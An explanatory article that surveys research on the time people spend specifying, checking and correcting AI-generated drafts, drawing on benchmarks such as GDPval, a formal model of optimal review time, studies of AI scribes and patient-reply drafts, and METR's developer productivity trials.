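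An analyst's department could pool its briefs, notes on investor calls and press summaries in the same way. If all three sometimes take figures from the wrong period, pooling would reveal it sooner. But pooling could also hide a fault that affects only the briefs, because good results on the other two tasks would offset the bad ones. Kellogg and colleagues haven't tested their proposal in a hospital, and they expect that very high-risk uses will still need human oversight and monitoring of each task.

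Test scores may not predict how well an AI performs in real work, even when nobody has changed anything. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to draft NIST guidance, draws on more than 500 test runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and says its preliminary findings fit a growing number of field reports of AI agents doing worse in use than on benchmarks.

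### Criteria that change during grading

A tester needs to know what counts as a defect before counting defects, but Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people often decide this while grading. Their tool, EvalGen, helps developers write automatic checks. A model suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each. The user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

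Nine practitioners tried it for up to 40 minutes each. Most used the researchers' task, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two of them first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

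Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and conclude that people can't completely settle their criteria before judging outputs. Criteria probably drift less at work than they did in the study, because the participants were new to the tweets and had little reason to start with firm standards. An analyst who has written fifty briefs already knows most of what can go wrong with one.

Experience doesn't seem to remove the problem, though. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, watched 12 people who had used models as evaluators in business systems. The participants worked on scoring tasks such as screening CVs and marking essays. They too discovered criteria gradually as they looked at outputs, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" The two research teams overlap, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

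A larger study by a different team suggests that people can apply stable priorities inconsistently. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them they would see it again. The two ratings agreed moderately, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the researchers gave much the same weight to qualities such as originality and clarity both times.

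Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings and used it to choose new ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they adjusted for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. That adjustment is uncertain, because the repeated idea's average rating rose by only 0.44 points out of ten, which could have been chance. Still, a test that relies on one round of human scores may partly measure how people felt that day.

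Early-stage research ideas are much harder to judge than revenue figures. In the brief, drift is more likely to affect questions such as whether a one-off gain needs a caveat. If a tester adds that criterion after grading 120 briefs, they have to regrade all 120, or the average will mix two standards. An analyst who thinks of it while checking a draft can add the caveat and send the page.

### Help with asking and help with checking

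*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes tools that help people write a prompt from tools that help them check the answer, which it calls *co-audit* tools. The paper, which came out of a one-day workshop at Microsoft, describes working with a model as a cycle in which the user writes a prompt, the model responds, and the user audits the response. One co-audit tool, ColDeco, breaks a generated spreadsheet calculation into intermediate columns with plain descriptions, so the user can see which step went wrong.

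A user who audits a response may conclude that it is fine, that it contains a mistake, or that the request itself was wrong. The third conclusion resembles criteria drift. For example, an analyst who asked for annual revenue may realise, on reading the page, that the manager's question is about the latest quarter. Better tools for writing prompts might have prevented that, but sometimes people need to see an answer before they know what to ask for.

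Gordon and colleagues distinguish co-audit, which means checking one particular output, from evaluating a whole system. The same tool can serve both purposes. For example, a screen that shows each figure in a brief next to its source in the filing would help a tester score 200 briefs or an analyst check one before sending it. The paper sets out principles and research questions, so it doesn't show how much time such tools save.

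### What a test tells the person checking

A good test helps the analyst decide which errors to look for. Suppose that, of the ten defective briefs in the department's test, seven had a figure from the wrong period, two had a number from a neighbouring row and one lacked a caveat. The analyst would have reason to check the period headings first. But ten examples are too few to justify ignoring everything else. An error that affects one brief in a hundred has about a 13% chance of not appearing in a test of 200 briefs.

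Analysts can also compare their own results with the test's error rate. If the test found defects in 5% of briefs, the chance that 100 briefs at that rate would contain none is about 0.6%. An analyst who has checked 100 without finding any is therefore probably missing errors, unless the model has improved or these briefs are easier than the ones in the test.

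## How much checking is worth its cost

A department that knows roughly how often its drafts are wrong can estimate how many minutes to spend checking each one, given how long errors take to find and how much harm they do if missed.

### The time equation

The expected time for a job that starts from an AI draft is

specifying + waiting + checking + (error rate × chance of finding the defect × repair time).

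People specify, wait for and check every draft, but they repair a draft only if it contains a defect and they find it. For the brief, comparing the draft with the filings takes 45 minutes, everything before that takes about five, and the error rate is 13%. If the comparison reveals every wrong figure and a repair takes ten minutes, repairs add 0.13 × 10 = 1.3 minutes on average. The total is about 51 minutes, compared with 90 minutes by hand.

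If the analyst still compared every figure, a perfect model would save only those 1.3 minutes, while halving the time per comparison would save more than 22 minutes.

*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulation of security teams that use language models to investigate alerts. The simulation counts the time analysts spend validating output and redoing failed tasks. Most set-ups lost money. With the most accurate models and little uncertainty, a team could safely invest about 10% of its normal operating costs in the system. Removing the cost of rework raised that to 20%, while full autonomy for the model raised it to between 80% and 90%. However, the simulation assumes that the finished work is as good as a human's, so it leaves out the cost of errors that an autonomous model fails to catch.

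### Review time in OpenAI's GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar calculation for professional work. In this OpenAI benchmark, experts compare a model's work with a human professional's on tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, professionals reported needing 404 minutes on average, and graders took 109 minutes to assess the work. GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, was about 90 times faster, so its drafts took roughly 4.5 minutes.

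Suppose a professional tries the model once, reviews the draft and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. Then

expected time = *M* + *V* + (1 − *w*) × *H*,

where *M* is the model's time, *V* the review time, *H* the time by hand and *w* the share of drafts good enough to accept. This is the time equation with perfect detection and a repair that takes as long as the original job. It leaves out the time spent writing the request. With GPT-5's 39% for *w*, the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the professional 1.12 times as fast as working alone.

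A professional who tries up to *n* times before giving up needs

expected time = (*M* + *V*) × (1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ)/*w* + (1 − *w*)ⁿ × *H*.

Here (1 − *w*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* drafts fail. With unlimited tries, that chance falls to zero and the formula reduces to (*M* + *V*)/*w*. For GPT-5, this gives 113.5/0.39, or about 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39 times.

Trying the model saves time only if *w* × *H* is greater than *M* + *V*. With GPT-5's times, *w* must exceed 28%. The older GPT-4o's *w* was 12.5%, so professionals would have been slower using it than working alone, and repeated tries would have slowed them further.

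Even a perfect model would leave the 109 minutes of review. Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, points out in *Counting the Bandages* that this limits the speedup to 404/109, or about 3.7 times, however fast the model writes. Including GPT-5's writing time lowers the limit to 3.56 times. The same reasoning limits the speedup on the brief to 90/50, or 1.8 times, as long as the analyst compares all nine figures.

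OpenAI has since reported much better scores. *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, says the model won or tied 83.0% of comparisons, up from 70.9% for GPT-5.2. A month later, *Introducing GPT-5.5* gave 84.9%. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for the newer GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article. The GPT-5.4 announcement has no new review times, so the GPT-5.5 row below combines its score with the times from 2025.

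| Model | Drafts accepted | Speedup, one try | Speedup, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| GPT-5.5, with GPT-5's times | 84.9% | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| A perfect model, with GPT-5's times | 100% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The 39% can be fairly compared with later scores only if it includes ties. It probably does, although the paper defines it as the share of drafts that graders rated better than the human's. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* shows GPT-5 at 38.8% on the same chart as Claude Opus 4.1 at 47.6%, and the paper gives the Claude figure as wins and ties combined.

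All these speedups are calculated, not measured. Some of the assumptions behind them understate the benefit of using the model, because a draft that loses the comparison may need only light editing rather than a full redo. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing drafts, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If professionals redid only those drafts, about 18% of the total, the one-try speedup would be around 2.2. Other assumptions overstate the benefit, because the formulas treat review as perfect and leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

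GDPval prompts also include the full context for each task, while office work often doesn't come with it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their outputs if a person had submitted them. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard for employees.

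If every draft needs repair, the saving depends on how long the repair takes. In the GDPval example, a model whose drafts always need work still saves time if fixing them takes less than about 290 minutes (404 minus 113.5). Epoch did remove basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### How long to look

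A reviewer can shorten the review at the risk of missing more defects. Lijo works out how much checking minimises the total time, including the time other people later spend on the defects the reviewer missed.

The model treats checking as a search. If a draft contains a defect, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

*s*(*V*) = 1 − exp(−*V*/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. This formula goes back to Koopman's work on search for the US Navy in the 1940s. If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of defects in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. Each further five minutes catches the same share of what is left, so the returns keep falling.

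A defect that the reviewer finds costs *R* minutes to repair. One that escapes costs *c* minutes. Leaving out specifying and waiting, which don't depend on *V*, the expected total is

*V* + *q* × [*s*(*V*) × *R* + (1 − *s*(*V*)) × *c*].

Finding a defect therefore saves *c* − *R* minutes. One more minute of checking costs a minute and saves, on average, *q* × (*c* − *R*)/κ × exp(−*V*/κ). The reviewer should stop when that saving falls to exactly one minute, which happens when

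exp(−*V*/κ) = κ/(*q* × (*c* − *R*)).

Writing *q*₀ for κ/(*c* − *R*) and taking logarithms gives the best checking time:

*V* = κ × ln(*q*/*q*₀).

If the error rate is below *q*₀, even the first minute costs more than it saves, so the reviewer shouldn't check at all.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped defect wastes 600. The threshold *q*₀ is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 5% of drafts are defective, the first minute of checking saves about 5.9 minutes, and the best checking time is 5 × ln(5.9), or 8.9 minutes. Checking for that long finds 83% of the defects.

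### Better models, cheaper checks and misplaced trust

The share of drafts that go out with a defect is *q* × exp(−*V*/κ). At the best checking time, exp(−*V*/κ) equals *q*₀/*q*, so the share is *q*₀ regardless of *q*. Above the threshold, a better model therefore saves time but doesn't reduce escaped defects, because the reviewer checks less in response to the lower error rate, which exactly offsets the improvement.

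| Error rate | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped defect | Checking, repairs and later costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 18.3 min |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 0.85% | 14.4 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 5.9 min |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 3.0 min |

Faster checking reduces escaped defects. If better tools cut κ from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold halves to 0.42%, and so does the share of drafts that go out with a defect. At a 5% error rate, the best checking time falls from 8.9 minutes to 6.2. At a 1% error rate, it rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1 because more checks are now worth the time. The total cost falls in both cases.

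A reviewer who trusts a model too much saves time on checking but loses more time later to missed defects. For example, a reviewer who thinks the error rate is 1% when it is really 10% checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and makes fewer repairs, so they finish each draft about 12 minutes sooner. But about 8.5% of their drafts go out with a defect instead of 0.85%, and the extra defects lead to a later loss of about 46 minutes per draft, which makes the net loss 33.5 minutes. Lijo's general formula for this net loss is κ × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*), where *m* is the factor by which the reviewer underestimates the error rate.

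Too much suspicion does less harm than too little. A reviewer who thinks the error rate is ten times higher than it is wastes about 7 minutes a draft. A department that isn't sure how reliable its model is should therefore keep checking. By the rule of three, the department in Lijo's example would need about 350 clean audits before it could safely stop.

### Where the model breaks down

The exact results depend on strong assumptions. Each draft has at most one defect that matters, repairs always work, and the reviewer never raises a false alarm. The reviewer also decides in advance how long to check, knows the error rate, and gives other people's lost time the same weight as their own.

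Lijo varied some of these assumptions. If the rate of finding defects rises or falls during the search, the logarithmic formula no longer holds and the share of escaped defects varies with the error rate. If reviewers stop at the first defect they find, the share that escapes is 0.60% at a 30% error rate and 0.84% at 2%, so slightly more get through with a better model. The result about misplaced trust holds for any search curve. A reviewer who underestimates the error rate never checks longer or lets fewer defects through than one who knows it.

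The exponential formula suits a long memo, where a defect could be anywhere, better than it suits the brief, where the analyst has nothing left to compare after nine comparisons. If each comparison takes five minutes and always exposes an error in the figure being checked, it is worth making when the chance of an error in that figure times 590 minutes exceeds five minutes. The threshold happens to be 0.85% again, but it now applies to each figure.

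If each figure has a 1.5% chance of being wrong, checking it takes five minutes and saves 8.9 on average, so the analyst should check all nine. If a new model cuts that chance to 0.15%, each check saves less than a minute on average, and the analyst should check none. Checking time then drops from 45 minutes to zero, while the share of briefs with a wrong figure rises from zero to 1.3%. Skipping the checks still saves time overall, although the manager gets slightly worse briefs from a better model. Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers produced a similar jump between checking everything and checking nothing, but nobody has yet tested these predictions on people.

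### The price at which skipping checks pays

The cost of an escaped defect, *c*, is usually the hardest number to find. A wrong margin might cost the manager two minutes or lose a client. Lijo therefore suggests working backwards to the *break-even defect cost*, the price per defect at which the time saved and the extra defects cancel out:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task ÷ increase in the share of tasks with an escaped defect.

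The analyst who sends the brief without comparing the figures saves 45 minutes but lets a wrong figure through in an extra 13% of briefs. Skipping the comparison therefore saves time overall only if a wrong brief takes less than about five and three-quarter hours to put right (45/0.13, or about 346 minutes). Most managers could say whether fixing a wrong brief would take more or less time than that, even if they couldn't put a number on *c*.

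The same calculation can compare AI-assisted work with work done by hand, as long as someone audits both. People make mistakes in their own drafts too, so the comparison should count only the additional errors in the AI-assisted work.

An experiment with GPT-4, a model from 2023, provides real numbers. In *Navigating the jagged technological frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. Lijo gives these results:

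| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 min | 84.5% | |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 min | 70.6% | 49 min |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 26.2 min | 60.0% | 47 min |

Consultants who had GPT-4 and the overview saved 11.5 minutes but gave wrong answers 24.5 percentage points more often. Using the model on this task therefore saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes (11.5/0.245). That is little more than the 38 minutes the task took without AI, and a client who had already acted on the advice would probably lose far more.

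On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it were 25% faster and did better work, so they didn't have to trade quality for speed. Today's models are much stronger, so these figures are a poor guide to how they would do on the same task.

It's also unclear why the consultants with GPT-4 made more mistakes. They may have trusted it too much, or they may have checked less because they knew a wrong answer in an experiment wouldn't harm a client. Lijo notes that an experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the stakes or telling participants the model's error rate.

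### When the worker and the employer want different things

Lijo's reviewer values the manager's time as much as their own, which real employees may not do. Suppose an escaped defect loses the company 600 minutes but loses the analyst only 60, in apologies and corrections. With κ and *R* as before, the analyst's threshold is 5/50, or 10%. At an error rate of 5%, the analyst does best by not checking at all, while 8.9 minutes of checking would be best for the company. The company ends up about 16 minutes worse off per draft, even though the analyst knows exactly how often the model errs.

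Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse this conflict in more detail in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker can do the task by hand, give it to the AI without checking the result, or give it to the AI and check the result. The worker gains if the task succeeds, loses if it fails, and bears the cost of the effort. The employer usually has more at stake in the result and bears only part of that cost.

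With the paper's default numbers, which are in arbitrary units, a worker can gain from handing a task to the AI unchecked while the employer loses. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer bears 30% of the effort cost. Suppose a worker is so poor at spotting AI errors that checking isn't worthwhile, and has an effort cost of 2.5 for doing the task by hand. By handing the task over unchecked, this worker loses 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 from the lower success rate and saves 2.5 in effort, for a net gain of 1.1. The employer loses 0.10 × 26 = 2.6 and saves 0.30 × 2.5 = 0.75, for a net loss of 1.85.

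A better AI can leave the employer worse off. A faster worker, who can do the task by hand at a cost of 1 with a 75% success rate, wouldn't hand it to the 65% AI, because they would lose 1.4 from the lower success rate and save only 1. If the AI improves to 70%, that loss falls to 0.7 and the worker hands the task over. The success rate then drops from 75% to 70%, and the employer is worse off by 1.0. This problem disappears once the AI is as reliable as the worker.

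Getting slightly better at checking can also backfire, because it can persuade a worker to switch from doing the job by hand to checking AI drafts before they check well enough for the employer to benefit. Huang and colleagues also find that a small change in the AI or in the worker's skill can move someone abruptly from doing everything by hand to checking nothing, so an employer might not see a gradual decline in quality first.

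These results come from a theoretical model, and the paper's one example with real data illustrates the model but doesn't test it. In that example, a clinician read 38 chest X-rays with and without an AI. With the AI, the clinician took 32% less time per case and matched the experts' labels on all 14 conditions in 39.5% of cases. The clinician alone did so in 44.7% of cases, and the AI alone in 36.8%. This looks like the pattern in the model, but the gap between working with and without the AI is two X-rays out of 38, which could easily be chance.

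An employer can try to bring the two sets of incentives closer. In the model, if the employer can see how much workers check, paying them for that effort makes checked drafts more common and unchecked ones rarer, although the effect depends on how good each worker is at checking. Rewarding successful results has more mixed effects, since the same bonus changes some workers' choices but not others'. Tight limits on time or attention can have the opposite effect. If a deadline leaves too little time to do the job by hand or check a draft thoroughly, workers in the model delegate more or check less, regardless of the employer's review policy.

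## How much time checking and correcting take

Checking the nine figures in the brief would take 45 minutes at five minutes each, but the five minutes is an assumption. Few studies have timed people while they check AI drafts, and many of those timed only part of the work. GDPval's graders took 109 minutes on average, but they only had to judge the work, not fix it.

Translators have been correcting machine drafts for longer than most workers, since well before ChatGPT. Researchers who studied them developed measures that are now also used to study other kinds of writing.

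### Measuring the work of correction

*Time Is Effort* (2025), a paper on grammar-correction tools, sorts earlier research on translation by three kinds of effort. *Temporal effort* is the time a correction takes. *Technical effort* is the editing itself, such as the words someone deletes or the keys they press. *Cognitive effort* is the thinking the correction requires.

Time is the easiest kind of effort to define. *DivEMT* (2022), a study of professional translators working in several languages, measures time per word of the original text so that long and short documents can be compared. Thinking is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe it directly. According to *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019), researchers infer it from signs such as long pauses in typing or how long the eyes rest on a passage.

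For technical effort, the most widely used measure is the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER:

HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) ÷ words in the corrected text.

Moving a word or phrase to another place counts as one edit, called a shift. HTER is based on the fewest edits that would turn the draft into the corrected version, so it excludes changes the editor made and then undid.

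Suppose the draft brief reads "Revenue in the last year was $14.2 billion" and the analyst changes it to "Revenue last year was $12.4 billion". The analyst has made three edits (two deletions and one substitution), and the corrected sentence has six words, so HTER is 3/6, or 50%. The two deletions only tidy the style, but together they add twice as much to the score as correcting the figure does.

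HTER measures how much someone changed, so it is a poor guide to how long they spent checking. Correcting one wrong figure on a 300-word page gives an HTER of 0.3%, but finding that figure takes ten minutes if it is the second one the analyst compares with the filings. If all nine figures are right, HTER is zero and the comparison still takes 45 minutes.

Translation research shows the same weakness. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) found that scores based on comparing the draft with the corrected text correlated most strongly with technical effort and moderately with time. They correlated less with how often translators paused and almost not at all with how long the pauses lasted.

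The score also depends on who does the editing. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared translators with language-technology experts and found that their average scores differed by more than ten points. The technology experts changed more, possibly because translators tend to follow established post-editing guidelines. A low score can therefore mean that the draft was good, that the editor tends to make few changes, or that the editor didn't check carefully.

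In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), doctors reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 patients with chronic diseases. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the content but didn't report saving significant time. According to the paper, this was because they remained responsible for the reports and so had to verify everything, including what they left unchanged. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the study included only a few doctors and didn't time their work.

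### What a better draft saves

The clearest experiment on draft quality involves audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what a video shows. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 people who had never written audio description each described five videos of about two minutes. They wrote one description from scratch, edited weaker AI drafts for two videos, and edited better drafts for the other two.

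The researchers produced the weaker drafts by simply telling the model to describe the scene. For the better ones, they gave it professional guidelines, a transcript of the soundtrack and its own descriptions of earlier scenes.

| | From scratch | Weaker draft | Better draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, easier videos | 38.4 min | 30.0 min | 14.0 min |
| Time, harder videos | not tested | 31.9 min | 13.9 min |
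| Workload, easier videos (0–100) | 42.4 | 37.2 | 29.2 |
| Workload, harder videos (0–100) | not tested | 45.4 | 33.4 |

On the easier videos, better drafts cut the time needed by 64% and weaker drafts cut it by 22%. The 22% saving is uncertain because the p-value that Do and colleagues report for it matches a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that drafts can only help. With a two-sided test, the saving would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance. The weaker drafts also didn't significantly reduce workload.

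Much of the extra work on weaker drafts was deleting clips (single pieces of narration). Participants deleted 11.3 clips per weaker draft, compared with 1.1 per better draft, and more than 80% of the deleted clips repeated something in a nearby clip. The weaker draft for a neuroscience lesson had 63 clips, while the better one had 12. A professional describer thought the weaker draft would probably need to be deleted altogether.

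Participants made about 23 edits of all kinds to a weaker draft and 5 to a better one. Edits fell by more than three quarters, but time fell by only a little over half. A straight line through the two averages implies that a draft needing no edits would still take about nine minutes, presumably to watch the video and read the narration. Nine minutes is a rough guess, because two points can't show whether the relationship is linear, but it suggests that checking takes time that edit counts don't measure.

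The participants were beginners, who are slow when working from scratch and so have more time to save than professionals. They could also check each clip by playing the video beside it, whereas the analyst has to find the right page of a filing. Participants left some inaccuracies in the drafts, so a shorter time doesn't necessarily mean the job was complete.

### Replies to patients

Some hospital software now drafts replies to patients' messages to their doctors. The software records when a doctor opens a message, starts a reply and sends it, so researchers can measure how long replying takes. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital in 2024. For each message, the clinician saw a draft by GPT-4, now a very old model, and chose whether to start from it or from a blank page.

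| Median time | Before starting the reply | Writing and editing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Draft, at least a tenth of the wording kept | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |
| Draft, almost all replaced | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |

Because these are medians, the first two columns don't add up to the third. Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft wrote for 14 seconds less than those who started from a blank page, but they took 19 seconds longer to start writing, which is when they would have read the draft. The difference in total time was small enough to be due to chance.

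Clinicians started from the draft 529 times and replaced almost all of it 302 times. Weighting the two total times by how often each case occurred gives about 163 seconds for a reply that began with a draft, slightly longer than for one that began with a blank page. Averaging medians is crude, but it shows how time spent on discarded drafts can cancel out the time good ones save.

The clinicians chose which drafts to use, so the messages in each row may have differed in difficulty. Replies that kept a good part of the draft had a median length of 54 words, compared with 34 for those written from scratch. If the extra words help patients, the drafts improved the replies without taking more time, but if they are padding, the hospital gained nothing and patients had more to read.

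A larger study, by Tai-Seale and colleagues, found much the same pattern. It examined 10,679 replies in primary care, comparing doctors who had AI drafts with others who didn't. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, doctors with drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts had reduced their burden.

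### Notes on a consultation

An *AI scribe* listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Studies report that scribes reduce the time spent on documentation by anywhere from almost nothing to more than two thirds. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the studies counted as documentation.

Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine family doctors as they saw people playing patients. Their main result is that AI scribes cut documentation time by 69%, but they counted only typing, handwriting and pasting as documentation, which leaves out reading the note. Typing fell from 329 seconds per visit to 99, while the time from the end of the conversation to the finished note rose from 155 seconds to 209. About 99 of those 209 seconds went on typing and 29 on waiting for the note,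 which leaves about 80 for reading, scrolling and moving the text into the patient's record.

The whole visit took 861 seconds with a scribe and 923 without. That difference could easily be chance, and so could the longer finish. Doctors also saw a patient without the scribe before each visit with it, so practice may explain some of the change. Still, the figures show how a study can truthfully report a 69% cut in documentation when the doctor's day is hardly shorter.

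*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Singapore in which trained observers sat in on 169 consultations and timed them. The nine doctors were experienced in using the scribe. The time they spent at the computer for each patient, including reviewing and editing the note, fell from 5.3 minutes to 4.5. Total time per patient didn't change significantly, but the share of the consultation they spent looking at the patient rose from 70% to 77%, so they seem to have spent the time they saved on the patient.

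Computer logs cover far more notes but can leave out time spent reading. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, found a median editing time of 93 seconds in Swedish clinics, which didn't fall significantly as users gained experience. They measured from the first edit to the last, so a doctor who read for two minutes and then changed one word would have had almost no editing time recorded. They also excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded edits. Doctors may have read those notes carefully and approved them, edited them later in another program, or thrown them away.

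Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, compared notes written with and without AI by the same clinicians in 14 American emergency departments. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note with AI, but spent about as long editing these notes as their own. Technical effort (typing) fell, while temporal effort (editing time) stayed about the same. The AI scribe may still have saved time overall, because the study didn't count time spent writing the first draft, which the scribe takes over.

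*For the record*, a review of these tools, notes that few studies measure the burden of editing. It cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, nearly three times the Swedish median.

The study with the strongest design is *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial of 238 doctors over two months. Doctors who received a scribe called Nabla spent 9.5% less time on their notes than doctors without a scribe. Those who received Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors with Nabla used it in only 29.5% of visits. If all the time saved came from those visits, the saving was about 32% per visit.

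That is close to the 28% in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, an observational study that found a saving of about 73 seconds per patient. The figures may be similar partly by chance, since doctors in both studies could choose the visits where a scribe would help most.

People save time when a draft replaces a lot of typing and they can check it quickly. Replies to patients are short, so reading a draft takes up most of the time it saves on typing. Notes are longer, so a draft saves more typing, and the doctor can check it quickly because they were there for the conversation.

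### Software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours, and forecast how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025.

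In one study, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterward they still believed they had been 20% faster. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

Checking and correcting explain part of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the code by hand.

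Becker and colleagues estimated from screen recordings of 44 tasks that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it. If the 9% holds for all the tasks, removing all the review would still have left developers about 8% slower than without AI (1.19 × 0.91 = 1.08). They also spent time writing prompts, and their screens were idle for longer than when they worked without AI. Some of the thinking that checking requires may have happened during that idle time, but a screen recording can't show it.

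The trial tested AI under difficult conditions. The developers knew their code extremely well, the projects averaged over a million lines, and many of the requirements for a good change weren't written down. Developers seemed to lose more time on tasks they already knew how to do. AI might well have saved time for a newcomer to a small project.

The size of the slowdown also depends on the calculation. When Lijo reanalysed the data, the typical task still took 19% longer with AI, but total hours rose by 24%, or by 34% without a correction for the AI tasks being slightly harder by chance. Because developers did each task only once, with or without AI, how often AI helped can't be determined from the data. It could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

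METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the experiment's results were unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

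The raw results in METR (2026) lean towards a speedup. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. But the missing tasks are mostly those where developers expected AI to help most, so METR thinks the true saving is probably larger and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. That seems right, although these data aren't enough to estimate by how much.

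A more recent pilot avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times. This shows how much a newer model can help people who already use AI, but not how they would have done without AI or how much of the 4.4 hours they spent checking.

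### What workers say

In surveys, workers report spending several hours a week checking and correcting AI output. The figure is 6.4 hours a week in the Work AI Index and 4.5 in a survey by Zapier. Workday's survey found that workers lose about 37% of the time that AI saves them.

The three figures measure different things because the surveys divide the work into different categories, and one may count as correction what another counts as ordinary use. Workday's 37% is a share of the time people saved, so converting it into hours requires knowing how much they saved. It is 3.7 hours a week for someone who saves ten hours, but about 45 minutes for someone who saves two.

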